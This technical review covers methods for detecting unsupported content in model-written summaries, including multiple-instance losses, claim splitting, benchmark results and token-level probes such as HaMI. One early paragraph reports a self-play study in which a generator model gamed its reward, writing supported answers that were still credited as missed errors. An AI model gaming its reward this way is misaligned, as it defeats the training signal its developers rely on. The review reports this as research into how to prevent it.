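| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 86.1 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 perform about equally well overall, but running 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. MiniCheck scores lower on summaries than it does overall, averaging 73.7 across the four summarisation datasets.

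In July 2026, FaithLens was still the best specialised checker in the comparison by Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Hallucination Self-Play*, trains a detector against a generator that is rewarded for writing unsupported answers that the detector catches only some of the time. The generator soon learned to write supported answers instead. The detector correctly passed them, but the generator was rewarded as if the detector had missed unsupported ones. The team inspected ten answers produced without safeguards against this, and none was unsupported, although the training data labelled them all as unsupported. With the safeguards, nine out of ten were unsupported. The resulting detector, with 4 billion weights, averages 84.4 on eleven datasets, compared with 86.8 for FaithLens. Neither study tested language models released later in 2026, which may well do better.

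### From sentence verdicts to a summary verdict

A user who wants one verdict per summary has to combine scores twice, over the chunks of the source and over the sentences of the summary. With M for the checker's score, d₁, d₂, … for the chunks and s₁, s₂, … for the sentences, the MIL assumption gives

summary score = minᵢ maxⱼ M(dⱼ, sᵢ).

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, compared such rules on eight human-labelled datasets of long summaries and concluded that taking the maximum over source documents and the average over summary sentences works best. With that combination, MiniCheck and GPT-4o both had a balanced accuracy of 63.3%. GPT-4o reached 64.1% when given the full source at once, but its accuracy on a dataset then changed by up to 7.8 points depending on the order of the documents.

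The evidence against the minimum is weak. With the maximum over documents, replacing the average over sentences with the minimum lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.0 point and GPT-4o's by 0.8. With MiniCheck's own fixed-length chunks, the minimum gave 63.5%, slightly more than the recommended combination. For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller judge, the minimum beat the average in every set-up. Wan and colleagues attribute a gain of 3.7 points over MiniCheck's chunks to natural document boundaries, but the figure for the chunks comes from taking the maximum over summary sentences. Averaging over sentences in both cases reduces the gain to 1.0 point.

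The datasets also differ in how people labelled them, which seems to matter more than the choice of checker. Annotators judged each sentence in GovReport, ArXiv and DiverseSumm, but judged only the summary as a whole in MultiNews, QMSumm and ChemSumm. The table averages the published results within each group. The other two datasets, PubMed and SQuALITY, have the same results under every sentence rule.

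| Checker | Sentence judgements, minimum | Sentence judgements, average | Whole-summary judgements, minimum | Whole-summary judgements, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, fixed chunks | 64.7 | 55.4 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| MiniCheck, by document | 60.5 | 55.6 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o, by document | 61.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 | 60.4 |

For these two checkers, the minimum works better where people judged sentences, and the average works better where they judged the whole summary. Each group has only three datasets, some with just 90 summaries, and Llama-3.1-8B doesn't follow the pattern. Still, the pattern agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that people's overall verdicts can track the average quality of the sentences. A developer whose reviewers give quick overall impressions may therefore do better with the average than with the minimum.

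The choice also depends on how the developer will use the score. For example, a checker might score two summaries of ten sentences each. In the first, all ten sentences are supported, but the checker mistakenly gives one of them 0.45 and the others 0.9. In the second, one sentence is unsupported and scores 0.2, and the others score 0.9.

| Rule | Supported summary | Summary with one unsupported sentence |
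|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.855 | 0.83 |

Both rules rank the two summaries correctly, so either would have a perfect AUC-ROC. With a pass mark of 0.5, however, both summaries fail under the minimum and pass under the average. Balanced accuracy, which Wan and colleagues used, depends on the pass mark as well as the ranking.

Taking the minimum sentence score also produces more false alarms as summaries get longer. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences would flag 19% of supported four-sentence summaries, and 51% of those with fourteen sentences, about the average length in GovReport. Averaging the scores avoids this, but a single unsupported sentence among fourteen barely changes the average. That small change can be enough to rank summaries, especially if faulty ones usually contain several faults. But in Bouke's experiment on RAGTruth, where the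 summary labels come from marked spans, ranking answers by their worst sentence gave a higher AUC-ROC than ranking them by the average.

A pass mark of 0.3 for the minimum or 0.84 for the average would correct both errors in the example. Finding such a mark takes some labelled summaries, so a checker trained without summary labels still benefits from a few when it is used. Training with the bag loss largely removes the need for this separate step, because it adjusts the sentence scores until their minimum fits the reviewers' verdicts.

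### Summaries that checkers find hard

Checkers can do much worse on difficult cases than their benchmark averages suggest. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench* from 750 summaries by ten language models, choosing source passages on which five existing detectors often disagreed. Experts labelled the doubtful spans, and each summary received the worst label among its spans.

The best detector, which uses GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Asking GPT-4o about the whole summary gave 56.2%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.1% and 55.2%.

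These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary summaries, because Bao and colleagues deliberately left out the easy ones. They also count a summary as acceptable if its only unsupported statements are "benign", meaning true or following from common sense, so a checker that correctly flags such a statement as unsupported is scored as wrong.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, removed the benign and questionable cases. The best existing method, which used OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, then scored 68.8%. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, judging whole summaries, scored 55.7%, compared with 79.4% on summaries from RAGTruth. Newer judges would probably do better, since GPT-5.2 scores ten points higher than GPT-4o on the twelve datasets above.

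Tamber and colleagues also used existing human judgements without training. Before asking o3-mini about a summary, they showed it the nine other summaries of the same passage with the experts' marks and notes. Balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. This works for a leaderboard, where many models summarise the same passages, but not for a document whose summaries nobody has annotated. A single label per summary would also give the judge much less information than marked spans.

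### What a developer's own verdicts can add

A ready-made checker has an advantage over a bag-trained model because it was trained on thousands of individually labelled claims. But that training did not draw on the developer's own documents, definition of support or existing reviewer verdicts.

Labels from the target domain can help a lot. Yang and colleagues began with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on examples selected with RAGTruth's human annotations. Before any self-play, it scored 93.5 on a RAGTruth test set, compared with 89.2 for GPT-5.2 and 86.8 for FaithLens. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, which it hadn't trained on, it scored 66.8, compared with 84.9 for FaithLens.

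However, the benefit varies by task. In separate tests on RAGTruth, the same team measured F1 for finding responses with unsupported content. On answers to questions, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the dataset's span labels scored 75.3, while the best judge scored 62.3. On summaries, the fine-tuned model scored 69.9 and GPT-4o with reasoning scored 74.6. Without reasoning, GPT-4o caught 87.3% of the faulty summaries, but only 56.0% of its flags were correct. The fine-tuned model caught 66.2%, and 74.2% of its flags were correct. Its gains came from training on span labels, and training on summary-level verdicts would probably help less.

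Definitions of support differ. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) labels "supplementary" sentences separately and counts them as faithful, while a stricter reviewer might flag some of them. The definition is easiest to change in a judge, because a developer can write it into the prompt. A fixed checker such as MiniCheck applies the definition used in its training data. A detector trained on bags can learn an unwritten house rule, provided that reviewers apply it consistently and the flagged summaries contain enough examples.

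A developer could also combine the two approaches by starting with a checker such as FaithLens and continuing to train it with the bag loss on their own verdicts. Jia and colleagues have shown that one can retrain a whole language model from labels on complete mathematical solutions.

No published study seems to compare a bag-trained scorer with a modern checker on the same human-labelled summaries. The closest is FRACTAL, whose full method narrowly beat its entailment model on AquaMuSe and roughly tied with it on WikiCatSum. That entailment model was weak by current standards. An entailment model of the same size, possibly the same one, scored 61.0% in MiniCheck's 2024 tests, where MiniCheck scored 74.7%.

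FRACTAL's test sentences were also artificial. Chen and colleagues report that a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on answers that a language model had been told to falsify, but only 66% to 69% on errors that models made unprompted. Part of that gap may come from the amount of training data, since the artificial set has 20,000 examples and the natural ones have about 1,000 and 3,200. But if altered sentences carry recognisable traces, a model trained on summaries containing them can exploit those traces and a ready-made checker can't, which would bias FRACTAL's comparison in favour of its own method.

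RAGTruth would allow a fairer test. A researcher could reduce the span labels on its training summaries to one verdict per summary, train a scorer on those verdicts, and compare it with FaithLens and a current judge on the individual sentences of the test summaries. Training another model on the original spans would show how much accuracy is lost by reducing them to verdicts.

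## When a sentence is the wrong unit to label

Testing sentence scorers on RAGTruth would mean converting its marked spans into sentence labels. This loses information because a sentence is itself a bag, usually of several claims, and is supported only if the source supports all of them. Suppose a sentence makes five claims, each independently supported with probability 0.95. The whole sentence is then supported with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. If an annotator labels it unsupported, each claim's probability of being unsupported rises from 5% to 22%, but the label doesn't identify which claims are unsupported.

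A summary's label is the minimum of its sentence labels, and each sentence's label is the minimum of its claim labels, so the summary's label is also the minimum over all its claims. The bag loss can therefore be applied to claims without changing the formula, but the bags get much larger. A flagged summary with four sentences of five claims each has 20 instances instead of four, and more than a million possible labellings instead of 15. If each claim had an independent 0.95 chance of being supported, only 36% of such summaries would be fully supported, so a developer would also have fewer bags in which every label is certain.

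### How much of a flagged sentence is wrong

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had annotators mark the exact words that the source doesn't support, which makes it possible to estimate what sentence labels discard. One answer includes a sentence recommending a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures. According to the source, those weeks give good pictures, but the best ones come between 24 and 30 weeks. The annotators marked the second half of the sentence and left the advice to schedule a 3D ultrasound unmarked.

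The unsupported part of a sentence can be a single word. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) discuss a 40-word sentence comparing two American employment laws. They want a detector to find the word "twenty", in a statement about how many employees a firm must have before one of the laws applies.

In *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024) converted the marked spans to sentence labels by counting a sentence as unsupported if it contains a marked span or lies inside one. One wrong word is therefore enough to label the whole sentence unsupported. Taken literally, the rule also misses a span that begins partway through one sentence and ends partway through the next, because neither sentence contains the span or lies inside it.

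This rule labels about 13% of sentences unsupported in summaries by Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two of RAGTruth's six language models. Yamada and Arase's figures put the marked share of characters in summaries at only about 3%, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 3% covers all six models and these two wrote nearly two-thirds of the marked spans. Comparing the lengths of spans and sentences is fairer. RAGTruth has 2,072 marked spans in about 635,000 words of summaries, so if annotators marked 3% of the text, the average span is about nine words long. The two models' sentences average about 19 words, and there is roughly one span for each sentence labelled unsupported. If spans are about equally long in all six models' summaries, around half the words in these sentences are unmarked.

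The typical span is shorter than that average. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports a median of five words across all of RAGTruth's tasks. Unsupported words also cluster. The word after an unsupported word is unsupported 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported word. Both results suggest that the natural unit is a phrase or claim, smaller than a sentence but larger than the single tokens that HaMI treats as instances.

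Some developers have the opposite problem: they need token labels but have only sentence labels. *CORTEX* (2026) trains partly on answers whose sentences GPT-4o has labelled, and marks every token of a flagged sentence as unsupported. If the proportions in RAGTruth's summaries held there, about half of those token labels would be wrong.

Finer units are also harder to detect. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the spans. On summaries, it reached an F1 of 59.1 for identifying flagged responses but only 38.8 for identifying the marked characters. Some of the drop comes from the stricter measure, which penalises a detector for marking a few extra words even when it finds the right error.

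### A loss for each of three labels

In *Fine-Grained Visual Entailment*, Thomas, Zhang and Chang (2022) trained a model to judge the parts of a sentence using labels on whole sentences. The source is an image instead of a document, but the losses depend only on the labels, so they would work just as well for text. A sentence is entailed if the image shows that it is true, contradicted if the image conflicts with it, and neutral if the image leaves the question open. Neutral and contradicted sentences both count as unsupported in this report.

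The method first converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning. Each node is a simple claim, for example that there is a boy or that someone is riding. Two linked nodes make a compound claim, for example that the boy is the one riding. The model gives each claim i three probabilities that add up to 1: eᵢ for entailed, nᵢ for neutral and cᵢ for contradicted. The sentence's label then determines the loss.

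| Sentence label | What it implies about the parts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | All are entailed | −Σ log eᵢ |
| Neutral | None is contradicted and at least one is neutral | −Σ log(1 − cᵢ) − log(max nᵢ) |
| Contradicted | At least one is contradicted | −log(max cᵢ) |

The paper omits the minus sign from the last formula. As printed, the formula would train the model to avoid finding contradictions, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.

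Suppose the sentence is "A boy rides a motorcycle home" and the model gives three of its parts these probabilities:

| Part | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a boy | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| There is a motorcycle | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The ride is towards home | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The loss is 2.92 if the sentence's label is "entailed", 1.21 if it is "neutral" and 0.69 if it is "contradicted". An entailed label trains all three parts. A neutral label pushes every part away from "contradicted" and pushes the third part, which is the most likely to be neutral, towards "neutral". A contradicted label trains only the motorcycle claim, because the other parts of a contradicted sentence can have any label.

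Sentence labels therefore differ greatly in how much they reveal about a sentence's parts. Five parts with three possible labels each can be labelled in 3⁵ = 243 ways. An entailed label for the whole sentence is consistent with 1 of these, a neutral label with 31 and a contradicted label with 211.

With only two labels, the same approach would give a loss of −Σ log pᵢ for a supported summary and −log(1 − min pᵢ) for a flagged one. This uses the product rule for supported summaries and the minimum rule for flagged ones, a combination that Makhija and colleagues didn't test.

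### Consistency between parts

These losses allow contradictory answers. The model could decide that there is no bicycle in the image and also that a girl is riding one. Thomas and colleagues therefore add terms that link each compound claim to its nodes:

- If a node is contradicted, every compound claim that contains it must be contradicted.
- If a node is neutral, no compound claim that contains it can be entailed.
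- If a compound claim is entailed, its nodes must be entailed.
- If a compound claim is neutral, none of its nodes can be contradicted.

Each term counts for more when the model is more confident about the claim that triggers it.

To test the model, two experts spent about 75 hours labelling the parts of 300 sentences. They set aside 208 parts whose meaning was unclear, which left 1,113 entailed, 306 neutral and 282 contradicted. The table gives the percentage of parts that each method labelled correctly, with the last row calculated from these counts.

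| Method | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the sentence's label and copy it to every part | 49.8 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 57.2 |
| Part losses without consistency terms | 88.9 | 15.5 | 9.6 | 62.4 |
| Part losses with consistency terms | 79.6 | 31.3 | 62.8 | 68.1 |
| Answer "entailed" every time | 100 | 0 | 0 | 65.4 |

A variant that labels every part entailed when the model predicts an entailed sentence reached 68.2%, the best overall result. That is less than three points above a rule that never looks at the image, though Thomas and colleagues present it as a large improvement over their baselines, the better of which scored 60.9%. If the three classes count equally, copying the sentence's label averages 64.4% and the full method 57.9%. The method is better at recognizing entailed parts. It correctly labels about 80% of them, many in faulty sentences,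 whereas copying correctly labels only half. This would help a reviewer who wants to know which words to leave alone, but that reviewer would also miss more of the faults.

Without the consistency terms, the model finds fewer than one in ten contradicted parts, probably because of the locking-on problem from FRACTAL's minimum. A missing motorcycle contradicts the motorcycle node and every compound claim that includes it, but the loss is already low once the model has found one of them. The consistency terms train the model to mark the others as contradicted too.

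The low accuracy on neutral parts may also come from the data. The dataset reuses sentence labels written for image captions as labels for the images, which made about 39% of the neutral labels wrong. Later researchers corrected the test set by hand, but their automatic corrections to the training set fixed only some of the wrong labels.

### The same rules applied to text

*Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) is the closest text version and appeared in the same year. It cuts a sentence at its noun phrases and scores each piece against a source sentence. In one example, the sentence describes a man in a wetsuit who walks out of the water carrying a surfboard. The surfboard is the only detail missing from the source, so only the last piece should be neutral.

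Their system has one detector for neutral pieces and another for contradicted ones. Part of each detector's loss is the squared difference between its highest score on any piece and the label the sentence implies. For an entailed sentence, both detectors should give every piece a low score. The neutral detector isn't trained on contradicted sentences, because they may or may not also have neutral pieces. The system nearly matched an ordinary model's accuracy on whole sentences, and its verdicts on pieces agreed with the words people had highlighted as reasons. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it did 13% to 16% better than the ordinary model on sentences from an unfamiliar dataset. However, these sentences are short, and model-written summary sentences often contain more claims.

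A follow-up paper, *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023), split the source instead. GPT-3 rewrote each source passage as a list of facts, and the model judged the claim against one fact at a time. Splitting alone lowered accuracy on a difficult entailment benchmark from 58.5% with the whole passage to 54.9% with separate facts. Training the model on the facts, still with one label per passage, raised it to 60.7%. Just under half of that gain came from extra facts that GPT-3 wrote after seeing the claim. On two of three unfamiliar datasets, the fact-based model remained more than four points behind the ordinary one. It also can't combine evidence from several facts, because a single fact has to imply the whole claim.

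*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) uses a modified version of the 2022 rules, in which a neutral sentence makes all its extracted spans neutral. For detecting unsupported content, this brings back the problem of copying, because the man's wetsuit would be labeled unsupported along with his surfboard.

### Checkers that split text into claims

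Several recent checkers avoid training on bags. They split a response into claims, check each claim with a ready-made model and combine the verdicts. *CLATTER* (2025) guides a reasoning model through these steps, including a search for the evidence behind each claim, and reports that this improves detection.

HallDetect, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, designed for an ordinary consumer graphics card, works in four steps:

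1. A compressed language model with 7 to 9 billion weights copies out the claims in a response.
2. The program divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which gives up to 31 overlapping pieces of different sizes.
3. An entailment model with 435 million weights compares each claim with each piece. The claim's score s is its highest probability of being entailed by any piece, minus its highest probability of being contradicted by any piece.
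4. The response's score is 1 − (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n), or 1 if any claim scores 0 or less. A score above 0.5 flags the response.

Oukelmoun and colleagues describe the last step as flagging a response if it has a single confidently contradicted claim, but under the formula a claim fails whenever the best evidence against it is at least as strong as the best evidence for it, even if both are weak. A response can also pass with a claim that has almost no support. If four claims score 0.9 and a fifth scores 0.05, the response's score is 0.495, just below the threshold. If the fifth claim's score drops to 0, the response's score jumps to 1.

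In tests on news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the faulty ones, depending on which language model extracted the claims, and 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. The same entailment model, given the whole source and the whole summary at once, caught 52%, but 83% of its flags were correct. HallDetect both splits the summary into claims and divides the source into chunks, so this comparison doesn't show how much the splitting contributed. On summaries of dialogues, HallDetect caught 82% to 95% of the faulty ones but raised more than three false alarms for each correct flag. Oukelmoun and colleagues accept low precision because they consider a missed fault worse than a false alarm in an audit. They haven't yet compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, and they call that comparison the most important next experiment.

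Splitting sentences into claims increases the minimum rule's false alarms, because a summary has more claims than sentences. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims would reject 64% of supported summaries with 20 claims.

Real verifiers can be less reliable than that. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 claims that an automatic verifier had rejected. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines, and 235 were consistent with them. Another 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. A strict test of support might reject those last two groups, but even then 39% of the rejections were mistakes. The audit covered only rejected claims, so it doesn't show how often the verifier rejects a sound claim, but it does show that discarding an answer over one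 rejection is risky.

In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) tested the strict rule by splitting 9,824 short sentences into facts and counting a sentence as entailed only if all its facts were. All four entailment models lost 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Since 89% of the sentences contained only one fact, the loss may have been concentrated in the other 11%. If all of it was, the best model's accuracy on those sentences dropped by about seven points. Training on separate facts raised one small model's accuracy from 76.5% to 86.6% on the 149 sentences with three facts, but on the 25 sentences with four facts, accuracy fell from 88% to 72%, a difference of four sentences. These results used the summed probabilities for all the facts instead of the strict rule, so one misjudged fact couldn't decide the result.

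Errors can also arise before checking begins. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify pronouns as HallDetect's main bottleneck. When a claim begins with "she" and the name is in an earlier sentence, the entailment model may match the claim to the wrong person and report a contradiction. The language model that extracts the claims can also omit or distort some of them, so part of what the response actually said goes unchecked.

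Splitting a sentence can hide an error as well as invent one. The ultrasound sentence could be split into the claims that a 3D ultrasound should take place between 20 and 32 weeks and that its timing should aim for the best pictures. The source supports the first claim and is at least compatible with the second. The mistake is in the link between them, which the split removes. The graphs in *Fine-Grained Visual Entailment* partly avoid this problem by keeping compound claims as separate parts, but this leaves more parts to label.

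### Faults that lie between sentences

A summary can also mislead through the way its sentences connect, even when each sentence is supported. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. GPT-4o mini produced them by rewriting summaries of television episodes and books so that the individual claims remain correct but the overall story is wrong.

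The simplest way for a summary to mislead readers with supported sentences is to reorder events. Suppose a source reports that a chief executive resigned in March and that auditors found irregularities in May. A summary might say, "Auditors found irregularities in the accounts. The chief executive resigned." The source supports both sentences, but most readers would conclude that the findings led to the resignation.

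Pronouns can mislead in a similar way. If the source says that Ortiz met Lang and that Lang later faced charges, the sentence "She later faced charges" is supported when "she" means Lang. After a sentence that mentions only Ortiz, it wrongly implies that Ortiz faced charges. A scorer that reads each sentence alone, as FRACTAL's does, couldn't detect either fault.

Omissions are harder still to label. A summary of a drug trial may correctly report that patients improved on the drug but leave out that patients on a placebo improved just as much. Strictly, this isn't unsupported content, because every statement in the summary is supported, but a careful reviewer might flag it anyway.

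In all three cases, every sentence is labeled 1 (supported) but the reviewer labels the summary 0. The MIL assumption rules this out, because it takes the summary's label to be the minimum of its sentence labels. The model can therefore reduce the bag loss only by wrongly lowering the score of a supported sentence.

Larger instances can solve part of the problem. If the scorer takes each sentence together with everything before it, as in Jia and colleagues' work on mathematical solutions, it can mark where the order or a pronoun goes wrong. But the last instance then contains the whole summary, which made their model collapse under the plain minimum rule. Pairs of neighbouring sentences would avoid that but would miss links between sentences further apart. Neither change helps with omissions, because no sentence in the summary states the missing fact. For new annotation, a separate box for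 misleading order or missing context would keep those problems out of the label used to train the sentence scorer.

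## HaMI, which treats tokens as instances

Instances can also be much smaller than claims. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) presents HaMI, a detector that treats each token of a response as an instance and learns from one label on the whole response.

A language model answers a factual question from memory, and HaMI estimates whether the answer is wrong. HaMI doesn't check the answer against a source, and its labels record factual correctness, so its results apply to unsupported content only by analogy.

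### Hidden states and where to read them

HaMI takes as input the hidden states of the language model that wrote the text, rather than the text itself. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's hidden state. A token's hidden state depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, but not on the tokens after it. A probe is a small classifier that uses hidden states to predict something about the text, without changing the language model.

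Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an early probe of this kind, called SAPLMA. They trained it on true and false statements about five topics, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this for each topic. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. A model's states could reveal an error that the model still goes on to make, because it writes one token at a time and can't take any back. Once a sentence begins "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is the second largest.

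Most probes take the hidden state of one fixed token, usually the last. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* criticises this choice, using the example "Boston is in the US." The last token there is the full stop, so the probe works only if the language model has carried the relevant information into that token's hidden state.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared probes at a fixed position, the last token, with probes at the tokens that determine whether an answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in an answer that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". The gain from probing these decisive tokens varied a lot between models and tasks. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, AUC-ROC rose from 0.71 to 0.85 for a 7B Mistral model, but only from 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. On mathematical questions, it rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for the Mistral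 model and from 0.82 to 0.95 for Llama. Orgad and colleagues needed another language model to find the decisive tokens, whereas HaMI tries to learn which tokens matter from the labels on whole answers.

Some evidence suggests that hidden states also carry information about whether content is supported. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes on three tasks with a source in the prompt, including news summarisation. One probe took a learned weighted average of all the tokens' hidden states and was trained only on whether each summary had any unsupported content. It reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for an expert annotator.

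However, probes trained on one task did poorly on the others. A probe trained on model-written summaries had an F1 of 0.17 on summaries that people had edited to add errors. A HaMI detector trained on trivia would therefore probably need retraining to work on summaries.

### From token scores to a loss

HaMI works in four steps:

1. A small network gives each token a score q between 0 and 1, which is high if the token looks like part of a wrong answer.
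2. For an answer of l tokens, HaMI averages the k highest scores, where k is a tenth of l, rounded down, plus one. An answer of 10 to 19 tokens has k = 2.
3. Training raises this average in wrong answers and lowers it in correct ones.
4. A smoothness term penalises differences between the scores of adjacent tokens.

With Q for the average of the top k scores, the losses are

L_MIL = 1 − Q_wrong + Q_correct

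L_smooth = (qᵢ − qᵢ₋₁)², for each pair of adjacent tokens,

and HaMI minimises their sum. The published formula puts each Q inside a vector norm, which changes nothing if Q is a single positive number.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives one wrong and one correct answer of ten tokens each.

| Wrong answer | Score | Correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | The | 0.1 |
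| capital | 0.1 | capital | 0.1 |
| of | 0.1 | of | 0.1 |
| Australia | 0.1 | Australia | 0.1 |
| is | 0.2 | is | 0.2 |
| Sydney | 0.8 | Canberra | 0.3 |
| , | 0.6 | , | 0.1 |
| on | 0.3 | an | 0.1 |
| the | 0.2 | inland | 0.1 |
| coast | 0.2 | city | 0.1 |

The first five scores are the same in both answers because the hidden states are identical until the answers diverge. The two highest scores average (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 in the wrong answer and (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25 in the correct one, so L_MIL = 1 − 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.55. Training on this loss raises the scores of "Sydney" and the comma after it, and lowers those of "Canberra" and the "is" before it. The other tokens get no gradient from L_MIL.

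With k = 1, this rule would be FRACTAL's minimum with the scores reversed. Niu, Haddadi and Pang also varied the fraction in the formula for k, set to a tenth above, from 0 (which gives k = 1) to a fifth. Performance was stable across this range, so averaging two tokens instead of taking one seems to make little difference on short answers.

Under HaMI's loss, unlike cross-entropy, answers that the detector confidently misjudges have little influence on training. Suppose the two highest token scores in a wrong answer are both 0.01. Cross-entropy on their average would give each of the two tokens' logits a gradient of about −0.5. HaMI's loss gives each about −0.005, a hundredth as large, because the loss is linear in the scores and the logistic function is almost flat where the score is near 0.

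The smoothness term penalises differences between neighbouring tokens' scores, which should be similar because each token depends on the ones before it. Unsupported words cluster together in RAGTruth, which suggests that this is reasonable for summaries too. In the example, the squared differences add up to 0.51 in the wrong answer and 0.06 in the correct one.

The paper doesn't say whether to add or average these differences. L_MIL pushes the score of "Sydney" up with a strength of 0.5. Adding the differences makes the smoothness term pull it down with a strength of 1.6, so training would lower the score of the one wrong word. Averaging them over the nine pairs reduces the pull to 0.18, so the score would rise. Averaging therefore seems more likely. The paper doesn't test HaMI without the smoothness term.

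### Scaling by agreement among samples

Another part of HaMI, which is optional, uses the fact that language models tend to give inconsistent answers when they don't know the right one. The model answers the same question several times, and a second language model groups the answers by meaning. If P is the share of answers in the same group as the one being checked, HaMI multiplies every hidden state h in that answer by a common factor before scoring:

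h′ = (1 + λP) h.

Niu, Haddadi and Pang set λ to 1. If Sydney is the answer in five of six samples, P is 0.83 and the factor is 1.83. If it is the answer in only one, the factor is 1.17. Every token in the answer gets the same factor, so the scaling gives the detector information about the whole answer but not about which token is wrong.

Sampling and comparing the answers takes about 7.6 seconds per question for a model with 8 billion weights and 46.1 seconds for one with 70 billion. A faster version needs no extra samples because it replaces P with a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the faster version raised AUC-ROC from 0.854 to 0.871, while scaling by agreement among samples raised it to 0.897.

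### Separating the two gains

Niu, Haddadi and Pang tested HaMI on four question-answering datasets with three language models. Each dataset supplied 2,000 training questions and 800 test questions, and they used 300 of the test questions to choose which layer's hidden states to use. The models answered the SQuAD questions without the passages that normally come with them and contain the answers. GPT-4.1 labelled the models' answers by comparing them with reference answers. Removing some doubtful labels left about 1,900 answers for training and 400 for testing.

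The table shows AUC-ROC for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, without using hidden states.

| Method | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.787 | 0.773 | 0.757 |
| SAPLMA, last token | 0.835 | 0.769 | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| HaMI without scaling | 0.854 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 0.823 |
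| HaMI with scaling | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.836 |

On TriviaQA, HaMI leads SAPLMA by 0.062. Without scaling, the lead is 0.019, and scaling adds the other 0.043. Choosing tokens may not account for all of the 0.019, because SAPLMA also uses a different network and loss.

Niu, Haddadi and Pang ran a fairer test on two datasets with two of the models, keeping the scaling and changing only which tokens the detector used.

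| Tokens used, all with scaling | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, SQuAD | Llama, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| Last | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.825 | 0.804 |
| Chosen by HaMI | 0.897 | 0.903 | 0.837 | 0.826 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 10 | 13.5 | 15 | 17.5 |

For Llama on TriviaQA, choosing the tokens raises AUC-ROC by only 0.007 over using the last token. With about 400 test answers, the standard error of an AUC-ROC near 0.89 is roughly 0.017. The standard error of the difference should be smaller, because both detectors score the same answers, but 0.007 could easily be chance. The average gain over the last token in the four settings is 0.018. Even the first token, which usually comes before anything that could be wrong, reaches 0.849 with scaling, close to HaMI's 0.854 without scaling.

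The paper also claims that token selection becomes more useful as answers get longer. The four gains are too irregular to support this. In order of answer length, they are 0.007, 0.030, 0.012 and 0.022. The answers are also so short that the last token is never far from the error.

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) repeated the comparison with newly generated answers, more training questions for most datasets and GPT-5 mini as the labeller. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, HaMI without scaling scored 0.865, below both SAPLMA (0.870) and a simpler last-token probe (0.879). With scaling, HaMI scored 0.923.

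The same pattern appears in the averages over all twelve combinations of dataset and model:

| Average difference in AUC-ROC | Niu, Haddadi and Pang | Fujikawa and Sato |
|---|---|---|
| HaMI without scaling, minus SAPLMA | 0.023 | 0.000 |
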